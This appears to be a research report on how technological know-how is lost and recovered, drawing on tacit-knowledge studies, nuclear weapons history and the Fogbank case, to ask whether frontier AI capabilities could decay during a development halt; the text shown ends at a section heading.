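# When technological know-how has been lost, and which parts of frontier AI could be

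## What it means for know-how to be lost

Know-how is the ability to make a working thing repeatedly. Most of it accumulates, as each generation learns what the last one could do and adds to it. But societies and organisations have sometimes lost the ability to make things they once made. The United States had to relearn how to produce Fogbank, a classified material in its nuclear warheads, and engineers who wanted the engines of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, could not simply build them from the surviving blueprints. Such cases are relevant to technologies that some people would like to see gone, especially nuclear weapons and, more recently, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The question for frontier AI is whether people could forget how to build these models if they stopped.

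The Yale Babylonian Collection holds three clay tablets of recipes that NPR Illinois' *Eat Like The Ancient Babylonians* dates to 1730 BC or earlier. One of them lists twenty-five stews and broths. In the translation of a pigeon stew recipe that Archaeology's *Recipes* (2016) prints, the cook halves the bird, adds other meat, water, fat and salt, and then adds breadcrumbs, onion, leeks, garlic and samidu, a spice nobody can identify. The recipe gives no quantities or cooking times. Atlas Obscura reasonably guesses that whoever wrote the tablets relied on the kitchen skill of their readers, who have been dead for well over three thousand years.

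A document survives, and we know that Babylonians cooked this stew, but neither amounts to being able to cook it. Having the finished object isn't enough either. The University of Florence keeps body parts that Girolamo Segato, an Italian Egyptologist, petrified in the years after 1823 by a process that preserved their shape and even their elasticity. Segato destroyed his notes and died soon afterwards. Étienne Fortier-Dubois's *We rarely lose technology* reports that nobody has worked out how he did it.

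Philosophers have argued for decades about what know-how is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys the dispute. Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is so. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but still cannot swim. Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, reply that know-how is knowledge of facts, grasped in a practical way that brings with it the ability to carry out each part of the task. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the beginner cannot swim. However, *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology* (Norström, 2015) gives a reason to distinguish the two kinds of knowledge in technology, which is that one leading intellectualist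 account has great difficulty explaining how people acquire technological know-how through training.

Ryle also observed that people speak of partly knowing how to do something, but never of partly knowing a fact. If know-how comes in degrees, it can be lost gradually, and an organisation may have lost much of its ability to run a process before anyone tries and fails.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

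Sociologists of technology make a related distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. The standard definitions come from a chapter by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*. Explicit knowledge is recorded in words, numbers, drawings or files, which others can store and copy without its author. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps could not be; people pass it on through shared practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi's everyday example is riding a bicycle, which children learn by watching a parent and by trying it themselves, often falling off.

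Knowledge that people have not written down is different from knowledge that they could not write down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, but whose machines kept destroying themselves. The technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The engineers probably lost weeks finding this out, when one line in a manual would have prevented the failures. Written instructions are less help with su filindeu, a Sardinian pasta of semolina, water and salt. The maker stretches and doubles the dough eight times by hand, which gives 256 threads. Anyone can read the recipe, but the maker has to judge by touch when the dough is right, and adjust for the weather and the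 hardness of the water. According to the Miami Herald's *The World's Rarest Pasta Is Hidden in the Mountains of Sardinia* (2026), even Barilla, the world's largest pasta company, could not make it, and it is hard to imagine a written instruction that would have helped.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that explicit knowledge, once widely copied and stored, cannot disappear short of a social catastrophe, whereas tacit knowledge can die out whenever no new generation learns it. Explicit knowledge that has not been widely copied can also be lost. Segato's notes existed in only one set, which was burned or thrown away.

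### Where know-how survives

A carrier is anything in which know-how survives. The four kinds are people, records, tools and supplies, and surviving specimens of the product. They decay in different ways and at very different speeds.

Whether know-how is lost depends on its practitioners, the people who can carry out the process now and not merely describe it. They retire and die, and their skill fades if they stop practising. They may also decline to teach. *These Italian villages still make the world's rarest pastas* (Fiorentino, 2026) describes an 86-year-old Sardinian, Giorgio Grussu, who once set out to teach his whole village to make a rooster-shaped pasta. He began with a neighbour, who folded it wrongly, and he gave up. Another pasta, su filindeu, has narrowly survived. Accounts differ on how many people ever knew how to make it. One maker told Fiorentino that everyone in the village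 used to help, while the Miami Herald says the craft passed down a single line of women for most of its history. Both put the number today at a handful, and the Herald credits Paola Abraini's teaching with bringing the craft back from near extinction.

Know-how can be lost when records are burned or thrown out. It can also be lost when records survive but no one still has the background knowledge needed to understand them, which the records themselves don't preserve. The Babylonian tablets were still legible after thousands of years, but scholars who knew them from the 1920s took them for medical texts. When Mary Hussey suggested in the 1940s that they were recipes, she was met with disbelief, Gojko Barjamovic, a Harvard Assyriologist, told NPR Illinois. A French colleague settled the question only in the 1980s.

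Tools wear out, and the firms that made them close or move on to other products. Supplies can also change without anyone intending it. Benjamin Foster, the curator of the Yale collection, told Archaeology magazine that the Muslim conquests altered the region's cooking so much that a Babylonian stew made from modern Near Eastern ingredients is "pure fantasy". The weavers of Dhaka muslin, Bengal's finest cotton cloth, depended on a particular cotton plant, and attempts to revive the cloth had to wait until someone found that plant again.

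Specimens are often the longest-lasting evidence of a technique and the least informative. A specimen shows what its makers achieved, and chemists can usually identify what is in it, but the temperatures, the order of the steps and the failed attempts leave few traces. Sometimes even the purpose is unknown. The so-called Baghdad Battery, a ceramic pot with a copper tube and an iron rod, may have been an electrical device or a holder for scrolls. Fortier-Dubois notes that it disappeared during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so nobody can now examine it to find out.

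### Four outcomes

Whether people can restart a process they have stopped using depends on which carriers are left. A process is dormant if it is out of use but could be restarted from surviving carriers at a known cost. For example, nobody makes the automatic hat tipper, a device that raised a gentleman's bowler for him, any more, but a workshop could still produce one.

An organisation may lose a process that others still hold. McDonald's changed the formula of its "special sauce" in 1991, lost track of the original, and in 2004 had to reconstruct it with a supplier's help. Matthijs Maas's essay *Technically Lost* describes this case and some on a much larger scale, such as the medieval Middle East, which gave up wheeled carts for centuries while other regions went on building them. This sort of loss can hurt the loser badly, but the loser can recover the know-how by asking those who still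 have it, hiring them or buying from them.

A harder case is when everyone has lost the process and someone later recovers it. When Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, the exact chemistry of its reagents was in effect lost, and a group called the Impossible Project had to re-engineer it. In the remaining case, nobody has recovered the process so far, as with Segato's method. A chemist might still work out his method, which would then belong in the same category as Polaroid's.

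*Technically Lost* uses a finer, ten-step scale. One step that is useful here is "withered" technologies, whose principles people still understand but whose tacit knowledge is gone, so restarting them means slowly rebuilding skills or industry. A dormant process becomes a lost one by withering, and the change is easy to miss because nobody is running the process at the time.

None of the four outcomes applies unless somebody could once make the thing reliably. Many famous lost technologies don't meet this condition. Archimedes' heat ray almost certainly never burned a ship. The Sloot Digital Coding System supposedly compressed a film into eight kilobytes, which information theory rules out. Its Dutch inventor died in 1999, days before he was due to conclude a sale. The Lycurgus Cup, a Roman glass vessel, looks green when lit from the front and red when lit from behind, an effect that depends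 on the concentration of fine silver and gold particles. Fortier-Dubois thinks its makers could not have controlled that concentration and got lucky, in which case there was no know-how to lose.

### A test for genuine loss

Know-how is lost when people who want something and can pay for it cannot make it without new research, even using whatever sources of that know-how survive. The definition is this specific because looser ones could justify almost any answer.

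Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has claimed that no technology has ever gone extinct worldwide, because somebody somewhere still makes each one new. The journalist Robert Krulwich thought he could refute this in half an hour. According to KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011), he tried carbon paper, steam car parts, Paleolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and found all of them still in production. Listeners then suggested other candidates, including the Roman corvus, a pivoting bridge with a spike that sailors dropped onto enemy ships. In *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, Kelly offered gangplanks as a modern equivalent. Krulwich conceded, though Kelly allowed that it "may be a game of semantics" whether the old and new devices were the same kind of thing.

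Whether the know-how for the corvus is lost depends partly on how exact a copy must be, since a gangplank counts as a corvus only if the copy can be very inexact. The test also has to specify who wants the thing. Nobody today needs to board a Carthaginian warship, so if no workshop made a corvus, that would show only that there were no customers. Failure to make something is evidence of lost know-how when someone has tried to make it. It also matters who tries, because not everyone has access to the same carriers of know-how. A retired weapons engineer's memory, for example, is available to her old laboratory and to hardly anyone else.

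The definition has to mention money because a process can be well understood and still too expensive to use. Modern engineers know how to make very durable concrete but mostly don't, since concrete that lasts a few decades is cheaper. The clause about new research is needed because, with no limit on spending, a buyer could pay scientists to reinvent almost anything, and almost nothing would count as lost. The line between practice and research is blurry. A cook who spends a weekend getting the quantities right is practising, and an engineer who spends five years finding out why a product keeps failing is doing research, but many real cases fall in between.

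Whether know-how is lost depends partly on how exact the copy must be. Foster says the stew is impossible to replicate, but Barjamovic's team has cooked three of the Babylonian stews, and he considers some of them good, the best being a beet stew with sour beer. Both can be right. Anyone who wants a Babylonian-style dinner could always recover the know-how with a library and a few evenings of trial and error, but a dish that an Old Babylonian palace cook would accept as her own is gone. Agnete Lassen, who worked on the project as the collection's associate curator, told the Yale Alumni Magazine that the results were maybe not entirely what the Babylonians would have prepared, and nobody could check. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise the same difficulty about archaeologists who have taught themselves to shape flint. They make good stone tools, but there are limits to how far anyone can tell whether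 they work as their Stone Age predecessors did. This hardly matters for dinner, but it is most of the problem when a part must behave inside a warhead exactly as the old one did.

Recovery means regaining the ability to make the same thing. Replacement means meeting the same need with a different technology, so that the old know-how is no longer wanted. Many popular examples of lost know-how are cases of replacement. The recipe for Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon, is still unknown, but no navy is worse off without it. Fortier-Dubois lists several materials whose original process disappeared but whose modern equivalents are easy to get, and asks how lost they really are. For a buyer, they are hardly lost at all. These cases are still evidence that know-how can vanish, but they reveal little about how hard recovery would have been, since few people had a reason to pay for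 it.

### The layers of frontier AI

Frontier AI is not one piece of know-how, and its parts may differ in how easily people could lose them. There are six layers:

- Ideas are the methods for designing and training a model, such as the structure of the network and the procedure by which it learns.
- Code is the software that puts those methods to work on real machines.
- Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns.
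- Weights are the numbers a trained model consists of, stored as files that anyone who has them can copy and, with suitable hardware, run.
- Skilled people are the researchers and engineers who can carry a large training project through to a working model.
- Chips are the specialised processors that do the calculations, both when a model learns and when people use it.

Different activities depend on different layers. A developer can train a new model without an old model's weights. Someone who already has the weights needs chips and a modest amount of code to keep using the model, but may never need the people who trained it.

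Whether know-how can be lost affects how long a halt in AI development could last. If developers stopped and some layer they cannot do without then decayed past the point of easy restart, the halt would become easier to maintain over time and might outlast the political will behind it. If no layer can decay like that, someone has to maintain the halt indefinitely, because anyone who broke it could begin roughly where the last project ended. People have already debated this question about nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a gap of perhaps two generations in design and production might let the tacit knowledge vanish, which they call uninvention. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside dismantling the materials, skills and institutions of the weapons complex.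 Even then, reinventing the weapons would be slow and expensive, but possible. With AI, forgetting how to build today's models would also do little for a halt if another method, needing different skills or fewer chips, could produce equally capable systems.

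## Skills that written instructions do not carry

MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninvention works only if written records, however good, cannot replace some skills. If such skills exist, competent people with a full description of a device should sometimes fail to make it work. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied two such cases in ordinary physics laboratories.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers

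The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Raising the gas pressure gives a more powerful beam, but electricity tends to arc through dense gas instead of spreading evenly, as the laser requires. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by firing very short pulses across the gas. It announced the laser in 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. The device was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

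Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To check for groups he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the North American ones that had passed the technique on. The laser suited his purpose because success was easy to recognise.

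Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Collins mapped twelve such links, and in four somebody had moved to another laboratory for a long period. Go-betweens could not pass on the skill unless they had built the laser themselves. He heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who had "all the particulars" but had never made one, and both failed.

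Some of the missing knowledge was very simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

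Direct contact could also mislead. One version of the laser had curved electrodes, and the laboratory that supplied the equations for the curve gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found this impossibly difficult. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

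The laboratories saw each other as competitors, so they didn't cooperate. Some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that the work has been done, but never enough for anyone else to do it. So the papers were inadequate partly because researchers withheld information, and not only because the skill was hard to put into words.

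Collins allowed that a laboratory might yet build the laser from published sources, or reinvent it without them, and that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. A much more detailed article had since appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory decided to follow it, its staff first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory's laser would work. By then companies were selling the device too, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Buying a laser takes much less skill than building one, but it is possible only while others can still build them.

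### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists planning detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, wanted mirrors made from a material with a very high Q because such mirrors would add less noise to the signal. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had reached even a quarter of that value. Some Western physicists had begun to doubt the Russian figures.

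In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Working alone with a piece of sapphire he had left them, the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of suspending it over three weeks, without success. When they wrote to him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. They kept going because they had watched him work and trusted him. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week that included ninety hours in the laboratory, the team measured a Q of over 100 million. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present, so the result did not depend on Russian crystals.

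To make the measurement, physicists hang a small crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and record how fast the ringing fades. Any friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy and gives a falsely low figure, so most of the skill lies in hanging the crystal. Checkhov used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group, and fine Chinese silk instead of their steel piano wire. He greased the silk, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose. Some people's skin produced better grease than others', and the Glasgow notebooks began to record whose grease was on the thread. He also spent half as long pumping out the air before each trial run, which left time for more runs. He kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result, and the leader of the Glasgow group thought this patience was the main thing they had learned from him.

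Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, mentioned that a fatty film such as pork fat was important where the thread touched the crystal, and it included a diagram with a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and the exact amount of pork fat to use can't be put into words.

Working beside the Moscow team shortened Glasgow's search, but a determined group could apparently succeed alone. Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported its own replication, using tungsten wire, in July 1999.

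### Which kinds of tacit knowledge could be written down

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between laboratories in person. First, scientists may conceal a trick, or a journal may have no room for it. Second, the expert and the visitor may attend to different things, so it doesn't occur to either of them to bring up the length of the thread. Third, people can convey some things, such as how much grease is enough, only by showing them. Fourth, experts may have habits whose importance they haven't noticed, which a visitor picks up without either of them realising. Fifth, people have some abilities, such as speaking their native language grammatically, without knowing how they do it. Collins thought that this last kind played no major part in the sapphire case.

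In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he reduced the classification to three:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, because of how they stand towards each other. They keep secrets, misjudge what the other person needs to hear, or have not yet noticed what they are doing.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
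- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding a bicycle through a city's traffic, for example, depends on local conventions that people learn by living among others who follow them. In Collins's picture, as Taber (2013) puts it in a review of the book, individuals are parasites that feed on knowledge located in society.

With enough effort, people could write down most relational knowledge. Scientists can often describe a somatic skill, and engineers can sometimes build a machine to replace it, but reading the description does not give a person the skill. Collins saw no way to write down collective knowledge.

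It therefore matters which kind technical fields involve. Taber gives the craft knowledge that limits transfer between laboratories as an example of the collective kind. But most of the details in Collins's two studies look relational, since one sentence about the capacitor or the thread would have helped a great deal. It is hard to know which sentence to write, because an experiment has an indefinite number of features that might matter, and often a feature's importance becomes clear only when someone else's copy fails. An organisation that wanted to record its skills before a halt in weapons or frontier AI work would face the same problem.

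Collins suggests that experimenters report how many months and failed runs a result took them, and how many it still takes. This wouldn't pass on the skill, but it would let later groups know how long to persist before giving up.

### The argument for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this approach to the bomb. Their argument has four premises:

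1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes judgement that nobody has fully written down.
2. New designers acquire this judgement by working for years beside experienced ones and by comparing their predictions with the results of tests.
3. If design and testing stop for long enough, the people who have the judgement will die without passing it on.
4. Surviving documents and weapons would not be enough to restore it.

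The conclusion is that anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to partly reinvent them. The third premise is hard to dispute if the gap is longer than a working life. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, on how much of the work depends on unwritten judgement, and the fourth, on how quickly capable people could rebuild that judgement.

The physicists at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory already understood the basic physics, and some expected the rest to be easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, from that autumn, had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Part of the increase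 came from a decision to do additional processing work on site, but much came from practical problems that had looked simple in advance.

This shows that nuclear physics was not enough. It does not quite show that the missing knowledge was tacit, since some of it could have been written knowledge from engineering and metallurgy that the physicists lacked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this possibility and think the historical record is evidence against it, but only tentatively, because the historians who wrote that record were not asking whether the missing knowledge was tacit.

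Their next body of evidence is how later national programmes fared:

| Programme | Start and first test | What it had from an earlier programme | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Nothing | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description from a spy | Many times the 70 people its leader first asked for |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Over 1,000 on weapons by 1952 |
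| France | 1955–1960 | No known help with design | Over 750 in 1957, and three times as many two years later |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Soviet training for engineers and some papers | Several hundred thousand in the whole national effort |

All of these projects took longer than the original American one, although everyone involved knew that it could be done. The Soviet and British cases are the most informative, because both countries set out to copy an existing American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet work, said that the spy's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work. Britain had over twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. Britain first planned for fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting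 industrial workers.

But the durations in the table are a poor measure of how hard design is. Britain had less money than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Each of these countries also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually a far bigger job than design. In the United States, up to 45,000 people worked on building the plutonium reactors alone, and the plutonium cost about a billion dollars at 1940s prices. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that for these reasons nobody can conclude that it takes a specific number of months or years to design a weapon.

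The case of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, avoids part of this problem. It opened in September 1952 with access to the national stock of nuclear material and to the documents at Los Alamos. However, relations between the two laboratories were bad, and few of the new staff had designed a weapon before. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and it did not have a success until March 1955. This fits the argument well, but inexperience was not the only reason for the failures, because Livermore had chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

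MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. The interviewees said that a new designer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and might take ten to train fully. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

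Weapons designers have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them. Many of the interviewees also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban would be easier to justify if written knowledge were enough. However, the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who had the most reason to argue that programs could do the job. Most of the interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, which is a more serious limitation. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, and the need for judgement in designing them is more open to dispute.

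Tacit knowledge also seems to matter more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later ones. Three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had.

### What a later programme would have in its favour

MacKenzie and Spinardi discuss the advantages that a programme begun after a long gap would have over Los Alamos. One is knowing that a bomb can be built. Many people in France thought that only a superpower could build one until the British test in 1952 undermined that belief. The Soviet team knew which approaches had worked, so it did not need to try as many at once. The Glasgow physicists likewise persisted because they believed the Moscow figure. Another physicist told Collins that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe in it unless they knew it worked.

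A halt could not take this advantage away, because a history book is enough to preserve it. It makes reinvention easier than invention, but the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes all had it and still needed between four and nine years.

Better machines are another advantage. Collins observes that a difficult procedure can become routine once equipment does the skilled part. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with commercial versions of some of the laboratories' programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to test whether such purchases can replace skill. Iraq's programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, computing power and imported equipment, but it still had no weapon in 1991. They attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people. But Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981,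 which pushed the programme towards a harder way of getting nuclear material, so the case does not isolate the effect of skill. The case is also old, which makes it weak evidence about what a programme could do with today's computers.

People who work in civil nuclear power and in some branches of conventional military engineering have skills that overlap with those of weapons designers, so a ban on weapons that left these industries running would keep part of the tacit knowledge in use. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that a state content with crude weapons might find a way to build them that needed less skill than any programme so far.

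### Simulation and archives after testing stopped

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, which offers a partial trial of the argument. An earlier voluntary pause began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Older staff remembered that people came to trust their computer programs more and more during that pause, especially after some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, a test showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons.

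To avoid a repeat of this, the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program after 1992. It paid for simulation and laboratory experiments to keep warheads reliable and designers skilled without explosions. The government also tried to preserve the ability to test. As Ritchie describes, President Clinton required the Department of Energy to be able to carry out a test within two to three years of an order. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises there, and maintained a list of retirees who had taken part in tests.

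This does not seem to have worked well. A 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had broken up long before, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. The report cited John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who thought the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". The Department of Energy's 2017 estimates depended on the test's purpose: six to ten months for a simple test with relaxed procedures, two to three years for one with full instruments, and five years for one to develop a new capability. As with the Babylonian stew, how much has been lost depends on how closely the original has to be repeated.

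Archives have a similar limit. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an admission about American warhead production that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Plant workers learned to fill gaps in the specifications, while suppliers closed and new safety rules banned old materials. Even a complete set of drawings would therefore not guarantee that a new part behaved like the old one. The later trouble with the warhead material Fogbank was a problem of this kind.

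Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke see the period after 1992 differently. In a 2012 study that Ritchie draws on, they argue that a body of knowledge is never static, and that people have to maintain it by continually repairing and revising it. They see the stewardship programme as one such repair. It gave the laboratories a new justification for their work, new facilities, and new ways of learning about weapons through simulation.

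This matters for uninvention because, if colleagues keep remaking their tacit knowledge as they work together, a laboratory could stay competent after its last experienced tester had left, although its competence would be of a different sort. The knowledge could also start to be lost as soon as a team breaks up, well before its members retire, and the dispersal of the American test teams suggests that this does happen. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument can instead give the impression that ageing designers hold the knowledge individually and that it is lost as they retire.

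Without testing, it is hard to establish whether judgement formed on simulations is as good as judgement formed on tests. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. Some of them worried less about having too few experts than about having too many confident ones, who would certify new or modified weapons on little or no data.

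Ritchie argues that tacit knowledge is only one of the things that must decay for nuclear weapons technology to be lost. Shared beliefs about what the weapons are for must decay too. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, which leaves a technology dormant, and strong decline, in which its parts have decayed or separated so far that reassembling them is very hard. In the 1990s the American weapons complex was moving from weak towards strong decline, although the government had no intention of disarming. Senior officials lost interest, officers saw less reason to pursue nuclear careers, and safety and environmental problems closed production plants. By one estimate, moving the work of a single closed plant elsewhere would take at least twelve years. Stopping the decline took deliberate effort and a great deal of money.

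This makes uninvention more plausible in one way, because a restart would have to overcome several kinds of decay at once. It also means the designers' retirement would achieve much less on its own, since a state that kept its plants, materials and laboratories could train new designers in them. MacKenzie and Spinardi reach a similar view, and say lasting disarmament would also need control over nuclear materials and a change in what governments want. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. They suggest that after a long enough gap, a country trying to rebuild its arsenal might need so much time and effort that other countries would notice before it had finished.

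## Ingredients and conditions nobody knew mattered: Fogbank and Damascus steel

The laser builders and weapons designers in the last section could not fully write down their skills, but newcomers could learn by working beside them. Some processes also depend on an unrecognised input, which is an ingredient or condition that the makers don't know the process needs. It might be a trace of another substance in a raw material, or a side effect of an old machine. The makers cannot record it or teach it, and they have no reason to look for it as long as it keeps turning up by itself. When it stops turning up, the process fails even for people who follow every instruction correctly.

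### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on its submarine missiles. The fullest public account of how the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers two programmes that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, ran to keep old weapons in service for another 20 to 30 years.

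The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. Production stopped, and workers later dismantled the facilities, except for a pilot line that had made small quantities for tests. By 2000, when NNSA began refurbishing the W76 and decided to make Fogbank again, almost everyone who knew how to produce it had retired or left.

NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant at Y-12, a weapons factory in Tennessee, early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Staff would practise on the pilot line during construction. NNSA would also consider developing a substitute that was easier to make.

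It dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. It also had better reasons. The Los Alamos laboratory could not yet establish with computer models that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. Nuclear testing had ended, so no new material could meet that preference.

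The pilot line ran from 2000 to 2003, and then NNSA moved its funding to other warheads. NNSA found some money for the line again in 2004. Staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less work than NNSA had planned.

The new plant should have started up in March 2005. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about the safety rules. Late in the project, NNSA insisted on stricter ones, which required equipment that could withstand bad weather and earthquakes. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction project and could not settle the disagreement. The plant started about a year late, which left one year to relearn the process instead of two.

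In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches had problems, and it had no usable Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, still wasn't ready until September 2008.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing the production problems took $22 million, and developing the substitute, work that NNSA had resumed in 2007, took $23 million. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would keep their skills. The $92 million total given in some accounts counts the $23 million twice.

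### The impurity

GAO described the bad batches but did not explain what had gone wrong. Los Alamos explained it later in 2009, in a *Nuclear Weapons Journal* article titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", as recorded in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes the article, engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and set it up in a plant that met modern health and safety requirements. The Fogbank they made did not work as the warhead needed because it was purer than the old material.

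The original purification had left behind some of an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later step in the process relied on that alteration. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled the impurity, because nobody knew that it did anything. The new purification removed more of it, which made the final product worse. Once investigators understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed. The plant now adds it in a separate step and monitors the amount.

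So perfect records of everything the original makers knew would not have been enough. Complete instructions would have described purification as a way of getting the material clean, and an engineer with better equipment would have got it cleaner. The original staff, had they been kept on, might have recognised the symptoms because they had seen similar production failures, but they could not have named the cause. Keeping the old equipment and supplies unchanged would have preserved the process without anyone understanding it. A chemical analysis of the material at every stage might have preserved it too, if somebody had thought to measure a contaminant that seemed irrelevant.

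In August 2009, NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it. It said that it had needed to rebuild its production capacity from nothing, and that retirements had made this harder. It also said that the new Fogbank was as good as the original, if not better. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints NNSA's answers in full.

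NNSA may well have had a list of the ingredients and steps for making Fogbank, but people who followed it did not get usable Fogbank and had to do new research to find out why. By this report's test, that is a loss followed by a recovery. Los Alamos, one of NNSA's own laboratories, also called it "lost knowledge" in the title of its account.

### How much of the delay was mismanagement

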